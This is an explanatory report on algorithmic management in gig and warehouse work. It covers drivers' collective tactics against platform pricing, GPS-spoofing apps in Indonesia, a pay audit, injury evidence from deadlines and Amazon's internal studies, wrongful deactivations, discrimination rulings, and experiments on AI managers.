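| What happens | Requests | Drivers online | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everybody is online | 50 | 50 | 1.00 |
| 20 drivers log off | 50 | 30 | 1.67 |
| The higher price puts off 10 passengers | 40 | 30 | 1.33 |
| 15 drivers arrive from elsewhere | 40 | 45 | 0.89 |

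Logging off together to trigger surge pricing should work best where drivers can talk to each other and outsiders can't arrive quickly, as in an airport waiting lot. It also depends on how many drivers join. If one driver in 50 logs off alone, the ratio of ride requests to available drivers rises only from 1 to 1.02. *Decline Now* (Sigg, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) collects 30 cases of people acting together to turn a platform's software to their own ends. The accounts it cites of surge log-offs run from 2014 to 2019 and include a local news report about Uber and Lyft drivers at Reagan National, an airport near Washington.

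Dynamic pay has since weakened this tactic, because a driver's pay no longer has to rise with the passenger's fare. A shortage should still improve drivers' offers somewhat, since Uber needs somebody to accept the ride, but Uber can keep more of the increase. The company had many other reasons to change how it paid drivers, so we shouldn't treat the change as a response to the log-offs.

### Declining cheap orders together

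Dave Levy and Nikos Kanelopoulos, who delivered food for DoorDash in Pennsylvania, noticed that when one driver declined an order, the app offered it to another for slightly more. In October 2019 they started a Facebook group called #DeclineNow, which urged drivers to refuse anything under $7. By 2021, when Bloomberg News published *DoorDash drivers game algorithm to increase pay*, the group had 40,000 members and the lowest offer was $3. Drivers reported that each refusal added about 25 cents, so 16 drivers in a row would have to turn down a $3 order before it paid $7.

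A driver who refuses a $3 offer because the trip would lose money isn't quite gaming the software, since the refusal gives it accurate information about what the job is worth to them. Refusing becomes strategic when a driver who would accept $5 holds out for $7.

The best-known evidence that declining orders works is an informal test by a Facebook page of drivers. Vice's *Organized DoorDash Drivers’ #DeclineNow Strategy Is Driving Up Their Pay* reports that drivers who accepted every order grossed $12.41 an hour, while those who declined selectively grossed $21.15. The test shows that a driver can earn more by picking the better orders, but this is true whether or not other drivers join in. When a driver declines an order, the raise goes to whoever gets the order next. The test therefore doesn't show that the #DeclineNow campaign raised pay for drivers in general.

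Sigg and colleagues used a mathematical model to study this second question. The software offers each order to a random idle driver. Members of the campaign refuse it until the pay reaches $7, while non-members accept any price. Orders start at $4, each refusal adds 25 cents, and a delivery costs the driver $3.60 in fuel and wear (six miles at 60 cents). A driver who makes two deliveries an hour clears 80 cents an hour at $4 an order and $6.80 at $7. If there are too few drivers for all the orders, members can safely hold out for $7 because nobody else is free to take the job.

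The campaign runs into trouble when there are too many drivers. An order needs 12 refusals to go from $4 to $7, so a member gets it at $7 only if the software picks a member 13 times in a row, 12 times to refuse it and once to accept. If nine tenths of the idle drivers are members, the chance of this is 0.9¹³, or about one in four. If half are members, it is 0.5¹³, or about one in 8,000. Non-members get the rest of the orders, often at prices that members' refusals have raised. Sigg and colleagues prove that drivers gain on average from a campaign of any size. But when the surplus of drivers is more than slight, non-members do better than members unless almost everybody joins.

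Drivers often far outnumber jobs. Sigg and colleagues cite a study that found 200 to 650 ride-hailing drivers for fewer than 75 jobs in a large Asian city. They suggest that group members work in shifts so that fewer compete for orders at the same time. In their simulations, shifts help large groups, but they also leave fewer members online to refuse each order, and they take much more coordination than pressing "decline."

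The temptation to break ranks also explains why #DeclineNow was so strict. Moderators suspended members who questioned the $7 minimum, calling the suspension "a trip to the dungeon." Critics reasonably objected that a single minimum ignored differences in local prices and trip distance. But a campaign is easier to undercut when members set their own minimums.

The model leaves out what customers and DoorDash might do. Its customers wait as long as it takes, and its platform keeps adding 25 cents without ever changing the rule. DoorDash said that drivers were free to decline but that coordinated declining slowed down deliveries. It also had several ways to discourage them:

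- It gave "Top Dasher" status to drivers who accepted at least 70 percent of orders and met other conditions. They got priority for new orders and could work at times when the app limited the number of drivers.
- It hid part of the larger tips until after the delivery. An order that appeared to pay $13 might turn out to pay $20, so a driver who declined it couldn't be sure what they were giving up.
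- It blocked tools that revealed the full amount, such as an app called Para, according to an opinion piece in Fortune (2023) by a driver who had won a seat in Colorado's legislature.

DoorDash announced the rule on tips in November 2019, only a month after #DeclineNow began, so it probably wasn't responding to the group, but the rule was aimed at the same behaviour. The company told drivers that showing only a minimum would spread the valuable orders more fairly. In WHYY's *Why DoorDash drivers went on strike*, it said more bluntly that many drivers would repeatedly decline deliveries that didn't have high tips. Drivers got around this rule too, by installing an old version of the app on a cheap Android phone and following a fiddly sequence of steps to see the whole payment.

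New drivers were another obstacle. Dubal told Bloomberg News that platforms use bonuses to attract recruits, who don't know about the campaign. In her experience, drivers who try to shift an algorithm are "always really disappointed in the end."

Drivers will probably still be able to decline bad orders, because raising the offer until somebody accepts is a cheap way for a platform to fill them. Banning refusals would also be awkward for a platform that calls its drivers independent contractors. James Farrar, the founder of Worker Info Exchange, reported in 2023 that Deliveroo had raised an offer by 52 percent, from £6.04 to £9.20, while he refused it for 90 minutes, though an extra £3.16 is poor pay for an hour and a half if no better job comes along. Declining has lasted as a way to avoid bad orders, but there is much less evidence that it can set a minimum wage.

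### Ghost accounts and account therapy

Drivers for Gojek, Indonesia's largest ride-hailing company, had less room to refuse orders. Two refusals within an hour could suspend an account for 30 minutes, according to an earlier study cited in Mustika and Savirani's *‘Ghost Accounts,’ ‘Joki Accounts’ and ‘Account Therapy’*. In Yogyakarta, where Mustika and Savirani did their fieldwork, drivers sorted accounts into *gacor*, which got plenty of orders, *anyep* ("cold") and *gagu* ("mute"). They often didn't know why an account had changed category. One driver's account went cold even though he had good ratings and never rejected an order.

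Some drivers used "account therapy" to try to change which orders an app sent them. Pulitzer Center's *The Gig Workers Fighting Back Against the Algorithms* (2022) describes Kejo, a Jakarta driver whose account mostly received food orders, which were hard to deliver in the rainy season. He had noticed that the app seemed to offer drivers more of whatever they accepted, so he rejected food orders and accepted only passengers. He went days without work, but after a week he began to get passengers. Other drivers sold this as a service, taking over a client's phone for a week and returning it with the account improved.

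Modified apps were a more direct method. Drivers called them *tuyul*, after a creature in Indonesian folklore that steals money for its owner. Some enlarged the text or accepted jobs automatically. The most popular, with more than half a million downloads, faked the phone's GPS location. It let drivers appear to be working while resting at home, collect bonuses sooner, or get orders from a busy spot without joining the crowd there. Mustika joined a Telegram group of more than 28,000 people in which drivers shared these apps.

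This is gaming in the full sense, and it can harm other people. A passenger may wait longer because the "nearest" driver is a mile away. Drivers in Yogyakarta used a low-tech version, asking friends to place fake orders from exactly where the drivers were parked. If the order went to another driver instead, it could hurt that driver's account.

In 2019 Gojek launched a campaign against the modified apps called #HapusTuyul, or "get rid of ghost accounts." Drivers it caught had seven days to uninstall the app before they lost their bonuses, and another 21 days before Gojek closed their accounts for good. Developers released new versions that were harder to detect, Gojek improved its detection, and drivers who got caught could quickly download another brand. Gojek also copied one of the apps' harmless features, which let drivers accept jobs automatically. The faking survived at least into 2022,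 but it was becoming riskier. Mustika and Savirani concluded that these tactics had not changed the relationship between drivers and the company.

Drivers in Jakarta achieved more by organising. For *Algorithmized Not Atomized* (2023), Qadri visited 30 driver communities there in 2019 and 2020, usually meeting five to 15 drivers at each. The drivers gathered at "basecamps," roadside shelters they had built, and kept in touch through hundreds of WhatsApp groups. The communities had elected leaders, shared insurance funds and an emergency service that could reach an accident before an ambulance did. Drivers had formed them to get help on the road and protection from occasional attacks by traditional motorcycle-taxi drivers, not to bargain with Gojek. Jakarta also had a long tradition of mutual aid, so it is risky to expect the same in American suburbs.

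These networks gave drivers influence that the modified apps did not. Before the 2018 Asian Games in Jakarta, one drivers' association threatened to strike. The transport ministry met the drivers and finally recognised motorcycle taxis, which previously had no legal status. Gojek began sending staff to basecamps to discuss changes to the app, and after a campaign by drivers, it passed parking fees on to customers at some malls and offices. It also courted some of the drivers' leaders with side jobs and early access to new features, which could make them less willing to oppose the company.

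Drivers were still protesting in 2025. Indoleft's *Online motorcycle and taxi drivers rally in Jakarta for better rates* (2025) reported that they planned to turn off their apps together during a demonstration. Indonesia Business Post's *Thousands of “Ojol” drivers rally at Presidential Palace, seek lower commission fees* reported that drivers at a similar protest demanded a cut in the maximum commission from 20 to 10 percent and an audit of the main platforms. According to The Jakarta Post, one platform has started selling drivers subscriptions that give them priority for orders. Drivers had sought roughly the same advantage through account therapy, which took a week's work.

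### Pooling what each worker sees

Most of these tactics began with workers sharing what they had seen. An Uber driver who reaches a surge area and finds no surge learns very little, because the surge may have ended a minute earlier, but twenty drivers who report to a group chat can tell whether the map is usually wrong. Sigg and colleagues give many examples of this, from Upwork freelancers trying to make sense of their scores in forums to Turkopticon, a site where workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk rate the people who post tasks.

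The Shipt Calculator made this more systematic. Shipt, a grocery delivery company owned by Target, used to pay its shoppers $5 an order plus 7.5 percent of the bill. In 2020 it began replacing this with an unpublished formula based on factors such as distance and the time needed in the shop. Shipt said the new system was fairer. Some workers thought they were earning less, but they could not check either claim.

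Organisers began collecting screenshots of workers' pay and typing the figures into a spreadsheet, which took hours. Calacci and Pentland (2022), in *Bargaining with the Black-Box*, built a chatbot to do this instead. When a worker texted a screenshot, the software extracted the size of each order and what it paid, then calculated what the old formula would have paid. For example, one order for $187.55 of groceries paid $14.00 before the tip, while the old formula would have paid $5 + 0.075 × $187.55 = $19.07. In return, workers could ask the chatbot for their own average pay and how the new system had affected it.

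After removing misread screenshots and workers with fewer than ten orders, Calacci and Pentland had 5,271 orders from 140 workers. They found that 41 percent of the workers had received a pay cut that Shipt had not announced, even though average pay per order had gone up. The new formula had moved money from some kinds of order to others. A small order that takes an hour to find and deliver probably should pay more than it did under a commission, but the higher average doesn't help workers whose usual orders now pay less.

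Organisers recruited the participants, and workers who suspected a cut had more reason to take part, so the share of all Shipt workers whose pay was cut could well be lower. The filtering matters less because Coworker.org, the workers' organisation involved, had already found the same 41 percent in a larger set of records from 213 workers, in *Data Shows Shipt’s “Black-Box” Algorithm Reduces Pay of 40% of Workers*. Some workers went on strike in Birmingham, Alabama, in October 2020 and demanded to know how Shipt calculated their pay.

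The audit worked because Shipt's old formula was public, so Calacci and Pentland could calculate exactly what each order would have paid before the change. If Shipt now replaced its secret formula with another, workers could still compare average pay before and after, but they could no longer say that a particular order had paid $5.07 less than it would have before.

### Which rules can workers learn?

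Workers can game a rule only if they learn it and it then stays the same long enough for them to use what they learned. Suppose that working out a pay rule takes records from 1,000 trips and that each driver makes ten trips a day. A driver working alone would need 100 days, while fifty drivers who share their records would need two. If the platform changes the rule every month, the lone driver will never work it out before it changes, but the group will have about four weeks to use what it has learned.

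Now suppose each driver faces a different rule. Sharing records no longer helps, because one driver's trips reveal nothing about another driver's rule. Each driver again needs 100 days, and the platform will have changed the rule long before then.

The tactics that worked, at least for a while, exploited rules that were stable and applied to everyone. Uber raised fares for everybody when drivers were scarce, and DoorDash raised the pay on an order no matter who had refused it. Account therapy also depended on a shared rule. Every Gojek account had its own history and received different orders, but a therapist could treat a stranger's phone only if the same behaviour had roughly the same effect on any account. Giving workers different results is therefore not enough to stop gaming if the same rule produces them. The freelancers in Rahman's study could not tell whether their rule was stable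 or whether it applied to everyone.

Platforms have other defences besides hiding a rule. DoorDash kept its rule but hid part of the tip, and Gojek kept using GPS but punished drivers who faked it. Workers could still respond to both, and did. A secret score that keeps changing leaves them much less room to respond, but it also makes it harder for a platform to get the behaviour it wants, because workers can't follow an incentive they can't identify.

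Refusing to work is different because workers can do it without understanding the software. A freelancer can take a client elsewhere without knowing how the platform calculates scores. Jakarta's drivers could switch off their apps without knowing how Gojek distributes orders, although they did need to know that enough other drivers would do the same.

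## What harm has algorithmic management done, and how strong is the evidence?

Food-delivery apps in China set a time limit for each order and penalised lateness, and time spent waiting at red lights counted towards the limit. Riders could not change the deadline, and their one reliable way to meet it was to ride through red lights. If an app allows 12 minutes for a three-kilometre ride, the rider has to average 15 kilometres an hour. A rider who spends four of those minutes at red lights has to average 22.5 kilometres an hour while moving.

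In August 2026 three Chinese delivery platforms announced they would pause riders' delivery countdowns at red lights. According to Sixth Tone's *China Tests Pausing Countdowns for Delivery Riders at Red Lights* (2026), the app of one platform, Meituan, now uses live traffic-light data to add the waiting time to the deadline. Meituan said it had previously used a rougher estimate to allow for red lights. The platforms will also give riders more time in bad weather and stop marking them down when a restaurant is slow.

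### Deadlines and crashes

The platforms' decision suggests that deadlines affect how people ride, but it doesn't show how many crashes the deadlines cause. Alrashidi, Sriram and colleagues (2026), in *Work-related musculoskeletal disorders among gig-based food delivery workers*, pooled 23 studies from around the world. Twenty-five percent of delivery workers had been in a road accident, across the 11 studies that covered accidents. Lower-back trouble was more common, at 43 percent.

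The 25 percent figure is rough, because results varied enormously between studies, which asked about different periods and different vehicles. One of the 11 studies, from Australia, covered 22 riders who were included because they had sought treatment for an injury. More importantly, all 23 studies looked at riders at a single point in time, so they can't separate the effect of a deadline from the ordinary danger of riding a motorcycle through traffic all day. *Occupational injuries and health risks among food delivery riders in China*, a review from August 2026, describes riders speeding and riding against traffic when tight deadlines coincide with congestion, which makes the link plausible but doesn't measure it.

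The risk seems to fall most heavily on people who depend on the work for a living. One study in Alrashidi and colleagues' review covered 5,746 Chinese riders and found more injuries among those who depended more on the income, partly because they took on more work. In another study in the review, of 1,650 delivery workers in New York, 25 percent of full-timers had been physically assaulted, compared with 12 percent of part-timers. But full-timers spend longer on the street, so the danger per hour may differ much less.

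*Algorithm-Driven Delivery and Urban Traffic Externalities* (2026) comes closer to showing cause. It compares how accidents changed in Chinese cities that the country's dominant delivery platform reached at different times. Accidents rose significantly after the platform arrived. But a new delivery service puts more bikes on the road, so accidents would probably rise even if every deadline were generous. The rise was larger where customers were less patient and riders more financially vulnerable, which suggests that time pressure contributed. The red-light change could provide a better test. Meituan is introducing it city by city and expects it to cover over a million riders by the end of 2026, so researchers could compare crashes in cities that have the change with crashes in cities that don't have it yet.

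### Why paying for speed costs care

In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published a model that explains this kind of harm. In the model, a worker has several tasks, and the employer can measure only some of them. If the employer pays more for the measured tasks, even an honest, hardworking worker moves effort towards them and away from the others.

Suppose a rider has 10 units of effort to divide between speed and care. The platform pays *b* for each unit of speed. It pays nothing for care, but the rider values care for its own sake, since it prevents injuries. The rider's benefit from care is 4 times the natural logarithm of the units spent on it, a curve that rises steeply at first and then flattens. If *c* is the effort that goes into care, the rider chooses *c* to maximise:

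*b*(10 − *c*) + 4 ln *c*

One more unit of care brings a benefit of about 4/*c* and costs *b* in lost pay. The rider adds care until the two are equal, at *c* = 4/*b*.

| Pay per unit of speed (*b*) | Effort on care | Effort on speed | Speed pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 2 | 8 | 16 |

Each time the platform doubles the pay rate, the rider takes half as much care. This makes sense for the rider, because at the higher rate the extra pay is worth more to them than the extra safety. But the rider is considering only their own safety, not that of a pedestrian they might hit.

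Holmström and Milgrom concluded that an employer who cares about an unmeasured task may do best to pay little or nothing for a measured one, even if it can measure the second task perfectly. In this example, the rider would put all 10 units into care and deliver nothing under a flat wage (*b* = 0), so some speed pay makes sense. The platform could also measure care and pay for it. If it pays 2 for speed and 1 for care, the rider gives up only 1 by taking care, and care rises back to 4. Stopping the clock at red lights works in a similar way, because waiting no longer reduces the rider's pay.

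Fining riders for dangerous driving may work less well than fining the platform. In the game-theoretic model of *Reducing Traffic Incidents in Meal Deliveries*, fining the platform reduces risky driving more because it leads the platform to stop promising customers unrealistic delivery times.

The rider example uses invented numbers, so it shows the direction of the effect but not its size. It also treats total effort as fixed, whereas a real rider can work a longer day and get tired.

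### Amazon's two internal studies

The most detailed evidence on speed and injury comes from outside gig work. Amazon's warehouse workers are employees, but software tracks their pace and flags the slowest for a written warning. *Failure to Deliver* (2025), a report by a coalition of unions called the Strategic Organizing Center, uses the injury records that Amazon files with the American safety regulator. It puts the company's serious-injury rate in 2024 at nearly twice that of other warehouses. The comparison doesn't show why the rates differ.

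*The “Injury-Productivity Trade-off”* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the Senate HELP Committee, which Bernie Sanders chaired, describes an internal Amazon study called Project Soteria. In early 2020, at the start of the pandemic, injuries at Amazon's warehouses fell 40 percent below the previous year's level. The Soteria team looked for the cause among 42 factors, analysing more than 4 million data points on about 423,000 employees over 28 weeks.

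One candidate was discipline for slow work. Amazon had stopped automatically writing up its slowest workers that March, and the team concluded that the pause had reduced injuries. In some warehouses, a worker's risk of injury doubled after a first write-up for speed. The team suspected that workers rushed because they feared losing their jobs. It asked to keep the pause while it studied the question further, but senior managers refused. Amazon later wrote up the slowest 3 percent of workers instead of 5 percent, then went back to 5 percent.

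The team also found that an extra 15 hours of flexible time off cut the likelihood of a reported injury by 15 percent. Actual injuries may have fallen by less, because someone with plenty of leave may stay at home with a sore back and never report it. In a University of Illinois Chicago survey of 1,484 Amazon warehouse workers, which Fortune (2023) covered, 69 percent had taken unpaid time off to recover from pain or exhaustion.

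In 2022 Amazon had a second team, Core AI, check Soteria's work, and Core AI reached the opposite conclusion. Workers who averaged 250 items an hour had little more than half the injury rate of those who averaged 100. Core AI suggested that some workers were both slower and more "frail." But its data didn't let it follow the same person over time, and people slow down after they get hurt. A worker in Pennsylvania told the committee that he used to pick 212 items an hour and could manage only 55 after a shoulder injury. Core AI acknowledged this problem. It also had data only on the speed each worker reached, not on the speed Amazon demanded, which is what would make people rush.

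The same problem weakens Soteria's finding about write-ups. A worker whose back is starting to hurt may slow down, get a write-up for being slow, and report the injury a week later, so that the injury caused the write-up. The fall in injuries in 2020 doesn't have this problem, but Amazon also stopped monitoring speed and gave everybody unlimited unpaid leave within the same few weeks, during a pandemic. Soteria is good evidence, but not proof, that pressure for speed contributes to injuries. The managers turned down a much better test, which was to switch the discipline on and off.

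In a smaller trial at one Washington state warehouse in 2021, Amazon moved pickers to a different job for at least a quarter of their shift. Muscle and joint injuries fell by half. The workers' pace dropped at first from 300 items an hour to 260, but by the end of the trial it was higher than before.

Amazon called the Senate report's main premise "fundamentally flawed," and Axios' *Amazon manipulates worker injury data, Senate panel's probe alleges* (2024) quotes the company dismissing Soteria as "debunked," but Core AI's study is too weak to debunk it. Amazon's win in a legal case is a stronger point in its favor. Washington's workplace regulator had cited the company for unsafe conditions, and a state appeals board upheld a decision to drop four of the citations, finding that Amazon had not put its workers at increased risk of injury. The regulator planned to challenge the board's decision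 in court, according to Bend Bulletin's *Amazon scores another victory in WA warehouse safety trial* (2024).

Technology has also made some of this work safer. Gordon Burtch, Brad Greenwood and Kiron Ravindran studied more than 140 Amazon warehouses from 2016 to 2020, comparing those that used robots with traditional ones (Such Science, *Warehouse Robots Cut Serious Injuries but Drive up Minor Ones, Study Finds*). Robotic warehouses had 40 percent fewer severe injuries, meaning those that kept people off work, but 77 percent more minor ones such as sprains (George Mason University, *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer*, 2025). The robots took over the heavy lifting and long walks. Workers posting online described the job as less exhausting, but some had to pick two or three times as many items an hour. The robots probably reduced the severe injuries, while the pace and repetition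 probably caused the extra sprains, but these changes arrived together and the study can't fully separate their effects.

### Stress and poor health

Research on health covers many more people, but it can't show that algorithmic management causes health problems. *The association between core functions of algorithmic management and work-related health problems* (Müller, Danailova and colleagues, 2026) uses a 2022 telephone survey of 27,242 workers in 29 European countries. Interviewers asked workers whether their employers used digital devices to monitor them, allocate their tasks or shifts automatically, or have other people rate their performance. They also asked about health problems that work had caused or made worse.

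Each additional function went with 6 to 11 percent higher odds of each problem, from fatigue to headaches. If 35 percent of workers with none of the three functions suffered from fatigue, 6 percent higher odds per function would mean that about 39 percent of otherwise similar workers with all three did. That difference is small for one person, but it could mean many more people with fatigue across a continent. Ordinary stressors, such as time pressure or bullying, were much more strongly linked to stress, depression or anxiety. Each stressor went with 85 percent higher odds of these problems, compared with 6 percent for each software function.

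The small figure may understate the harm. Müller and colleagues compared workers who had the same number of stressors, and they counted time pressure as a stressor. If the software makes people rush and rushing makes them ill, this comparison removes much of the software's effect. The figure could also overstate the harm, because employers who watch their staff closely may treat them badly in other ways that the survey didn't measure.

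Of the three functions, only monitoring was associated with all five health problems. The link with accidents was the least consistent. It didn't hold in most of the 29 countries tested and was statistically significant only in Greece and Sweden. With that many tests, the Greek result could easily be due to chance, but the Swedish result is too strong to dismiss that way.

A separate Swedish study, *Algorithmic management is associated with psychological distress, musculoskeletal pain, and occupational accidents* (Nilsson, Bodin and colleagues, 2025), also found a link with accidents. It surveyed 978 drivers and warehouse workers and scored how far software directed and monitored each of them. After adjusting for age, income and other differences, it found severe psychological distress 2.1 times as common in the most heavily managed group as in the least. Accidents that led to sick leave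 were 1.9 times as common, and frequent muscle or joint pain 1.5 times. The unadjusted figures imply that about one in six of the least managed workers were severely distressed, compared with nearly half of the most managed.

These effects are much larger than the European ones. This may be partly because the European survey also counted rota apps as algorithmic management, and the average rota app is less intrusive than logistics software. But the most heavily managed group had only 84 people, and the researchers recruited through Facebook and Instagram, where unhappy workers may have been more willing to take part. They found no clear effect on sleep after adjustment, and the results were less consistent for warehouse workers than for drivers.

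We can't learn much about gig workers from either study. Nilsson and colleagues excluded the seven platform workers who answered, and Müller and colleagues' sample consisted mostly of permanent employees, many of them university graduates. Gig workers have less security but more freedom over their hours, so the effect on them could be larger or smaller. *Algorithmic management and gig workers' workplace wellbeing* cites research in which some delivery workers feel more motivated and independent when software organises their tasks, while others find that constant monitoring speeds up the work and makes it feel less human. Many of Cameron's drivers enjoyed the job, which is another reason not to assume that software makes every worker unhappy.

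### How often do platforms deactivate the wrong person?

A driver whose account is deactivated immediately loses the income from it, so the harm is clear without a statistical study. It is harder to find out how often platforms deactivate drivers wrongly.

In a small Texas survey by Human Rights Watch, platforms had later cleared nearly half of the workers they had automatically fired, though very few respondents had lost an account. By contrast, Work-Bites' *NYC App-Based Drivers* reports that a New York drivers' organisation found that 95 percent of the 154 drivers who had appealed to Uber were still locked out, as were 98 percent of the 86 who had appealed to Lyft.

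Differences in who answered the surveys may explain much of the gap. Drivers who got their accounts back have less reason to fill in a survey about deactivation, which would make appeals in New York look less likely to succeed than they are. A failed appeal could mean that the platform ignored a good case or that its original decision was right. Lyft said that the survey was not representative and that a member of its safety team reviews the evidence when a driver appeals, according to Documented's *New Report Reveals Uber and Lyft’s ‘Unfair’ Driver Deactivation Practices*.

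A larger survey, Asian Law Caucus' *Fired by An App* (2023), covered 810 current and former California drivers and was offered in four languages. Gabrielle Bienasz reported in Entrepreneur that 67 percent of them had been deactivated, a figure that includes temporary suspensions. Uber says the most common cause of deactivation is a background check problem, which could be anything from a serious conviction to an administrative error. Action Center on Race and the Economy's *Driven Out By AI* surveyed 727 drivers from across the United States. It can describe what happened to them and how their appeals went, but it can't show how common deactivation is because all of them had been deactivated.

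Individual cases at least prove that mistakes happen and can last. In June 2026, Uber reinstated several Chicago drivers who said it had wrongly removed them, after they complained to a local television station, according to ABC7 Chicago's *More Chicago-area rideshare drivers reinstated after investigation into deactivation complaints* (2026). To find the error rate, an independent reviewer would have to check the evidence behind a random sample of deactivations, and only the platforms have the records needed.

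### Discrimination by ranking and by camera

The Californian survey also found that drivers of colour and immigrants were more likely to have lost access to their accounts. Rideshare Drivers United, the drivers' group that helped run the survey, attributes this in *Fired By App* (2023) to biased customers and software that acts on their complaints. This is plausible, because a platform that treats all complaints alike will pass on any prejudice in them. But the gap could also come from longer hours, different areas or errors in background checks, and the survey can't separate these explanations.

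An Italian court instead examined the rule itself. Deliveroo's riders in Italy used to book their shifts in advance, and the app ranked them by reliability and by how often they worked at the busiest times. The best-ranked riders could book from 11 a.m. on Monday, and the rest from 3 or 5 p.m., by which time many of the good shifts had gone. Riders lost points for missing a booked shift or cancelling it less than 24 hours ahead. Three unions argued that this punished riders for going on strike.

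On 31 December 2020 the Bologna court agreed and ordered Deliveroo to pay the unions €50,000. It found indirect discrimination, which means that a rule applies equally to everybody but puts a protected group at a disadvantage. A rider who missed a shift would lose the same points in the ranking whether they had overslept, were on strike, were ill or had an emergency with a child. Deliveroo already made exceptions for some accidents and for technical faults in the app, so the court treated its failure to make others as a choice.

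Deliveroo, which had already dropped the system, objected that nobody had identified a single rider who had suffered from it. That is true, and it limits what we can learn from the ruling about the size of the harm. But causation is much easier to establish here than in the surveys. The ranking took points from strikers under its own rules, so no sample is needed to show that it did. The court did not see the code, but the booking terms were enough for it to reach its decision.

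The Uber Eats dispute in Britain was about software whose errors are harder to see. Pa Edrissa Manjang, a Black courier in Oxfordshire, had to take selfies several times a day so that the app could check that he was the account holder. Uber removed him in 2021, citing repeated mismatches between his selfies and his profile photo. He brought a race discrimination claim with support from the App Drivers and Couriers Union and Britain's equality regulator, the Equality and Human Rights Commission.

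Even a face check with a very low error rate can wrongly reject many couriers, because they take it so often. Manjang's case never established the real error rates, but suppose the software wrongly rejects one selfie in 1,000 from white couriers and three in 1,000 from Black couriers. Over 1,000 checks, or about a year at four a day, a white courier would have a 63 percent chance of at least one false rejection and a Black courier a 95 percent chance. If the platform acts only after several failures, the gap between the two groups can be even wider.

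Uber said that its checks included human review and that the face check was not the reason Manjang had lost access. He later got his account back. Uber settled his claim in March 2024 for an undisclosed sum, so the tribunal never decided whether the software had failed to recognise him because he was Black. His mismatches alone could not have shown this. Showing it would require Uber's rejection rates for couriers of different races and a check of how many of those rejections were wrong.

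## What do experiments with AI managers show?

Gig apps combined an unseen boss, a secret pay formula and the threat of deactivation, so it is hard to tell from fieldwork which of the three bothered workers. Experimenters can keep the work and the pay the same and change only whether a person or an AI is in charge. Other researchers use no human participants and test how well an AI model plans a project and assigns the work.

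### A $1.30 bonus

People tend to dislike the idea of an AI boss. In *Toward human-centered AI management*, Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2024) surveyed 488 people in Britain, and 66 percent disapproved of replacing human managers with AI. About half as many objected to AI assistants or co-workers. Opposition was linked much more to worries about losing autonomy and having nowhere to appeal than to views of the AI's competence.

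The same researchers then ran a field experiment with 504 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each worker took a 15-minute, 100-question personality test, knowing that a manager would pay a $1.30 bonus to those it judged had taken the test seriously. The researchers told 266 workers, chosen at random, that the manager was an algorithm, and told the other 238 that it was a researcher. Both managers applied the same criteria, which included whether a worker had disagreed with the statement "I can count from one to twenty-five." The next day 363 workers came back for the verdict, and the researchers deliberately gave about half of them the wrong one.

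The type of manager made no significant difference. Under the algorithm, 63.9 percent of workers took the test seriously, compared with 64.3 percent under the researcher. The two groups reported similar effort, enjoyment and autonomy, and similar willingness to do such a task again. Serious workers who were refused the bonus thought the decision unfair, but no more so when the algorithm had made it than when the researcher had. Among workers who had been careless, the effect of manager type on fairness ratings was closer to significance (p = 0.07).

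With groups of this size, the true gap in careful work could still be about eight percentage points in either direction. The managers also did very little. The algorithm was a short script with fixed rules, and neither manager gave instructions or any feedback beyond a single verdict.

Dong and colleagues suggest that people imagine AI management to be worse than they find it. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on AI and employment, also describes a gap between attitudes and behaviour. That may be right, but Britons in the survey were asked about replacing managers in general, while online pieceworkers in the experiment were asked about one test. Someone could accept an algorithm checking their answers and still object to one deciding their promotion.

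### Lower status under an algorithm

Jago, Raveendhran and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic management diminishes status*, asked instead whether having an algorithm for a boss makes people feel less respected. They ran five studies and registered their plans for each in advance. In the first four, American adults only imagined the situation, then rated status on a seven-point scale:

| Study | People | What they imagined | Status under a person | Status under an algorithm |
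|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 229 | An algorithm replacing their current boss | 5.14 | 4.67 |
| 2 | 203 | A remote data job | 4.69 | 4.21 |
| 3 | 203 | A new boss at a consulting firm | 4.21 | 3.92 |
| 4 | 802 | Themselves or a colleague in a remote data job | 4.09 | 3.69 |

The third result just missed statistical significance, but all four are in the same direction. Jago and colleagues attribute the drop in status to an assumption that algorithms can manage only simple jobs. Participants in the third and fourth studies did rate algorithm-managed jobs as less complex. Lower status didn't necessarily put people off, though. When the second study offered real job advertisements, 103 people asked for jobs with an algorithmic manager, perhaps out of curiosity, and 99 asked for jobs with a human one.

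The fifth study used a working AI manager built on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. Its 202 participants had to think of a name for a coffee shop in Los Angeles. GPT-3 commented on each person's first idea, the manager asked for a better one, and GPT-3 scored the new idea out of 50. The top 20% of participants would earn an extra dollar. Everybody had the same AI manager, but the researchers told some participants that it was a person. A 20-second pause before each reply made this believable.

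People who thought they had an algorithmic manager felt, both before and after the task, that the company saw them as lower in status, and there was no sign that experience narrowed the gap. They also reported being treated with less politeness, dignity and respect, although the same software had written everyone's feedback. The label had a small effect, accounting for only about 3 percent of the variation in status ratings. Participants answered the same questions twice in one sitting, so the gap may have persisted partly because some stuck to their first answers.

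Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues describe a similar effect, an "empathy penalty," in which people rate the same supportive message as less empathetic when they think an AI wrote it. Both findings give deployers a reason to hide that the manager is an AI. Dong and colleagues warn that their null result doesn't justify managing people by AI without telling them.

### Why the results differ

The two live experiments contradict each other less than they seem to. A worker can feel looked down on and still answer a personality test carefully, and the Mechanical Turk study had no questions about status. Both studies included questions about fairness, but those on Mechanical Turk covered whether the procedure was unbiased and whether the result reflected the worker's effort, while those in the coffee-shop study covered respectful treatment.

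Sample size is an unlikely explanation, because the Mechanical Turk study was easily large enough to detect a gap in motivation the size of the status gap in the GPT-3 study, about a third of a standard deviation. The difference in tasks seems a better explanation. People have little reason to feel insulted when a script checks whether they are paying attention, but someone who has just invented a name may care more about who judges it.

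The GPT-3 study by Jago and colleagues also predates ChatGPT, so most people at the time had never seen software write a fluent critique. If status falls because people think algorithms can handle only simple work, the effect should shrink as they see AI do harder things. A newer experiment, *Visual Anthropomorphism Shifts Evaluations of Gendered AI Managers* (2026), told players that an AI manager would choose the best of them for a bonus, and surveyed their views of AI managers before and after. The choice was random, so this experiment too tests how people react to a described manager and an outcome, not to being managed.

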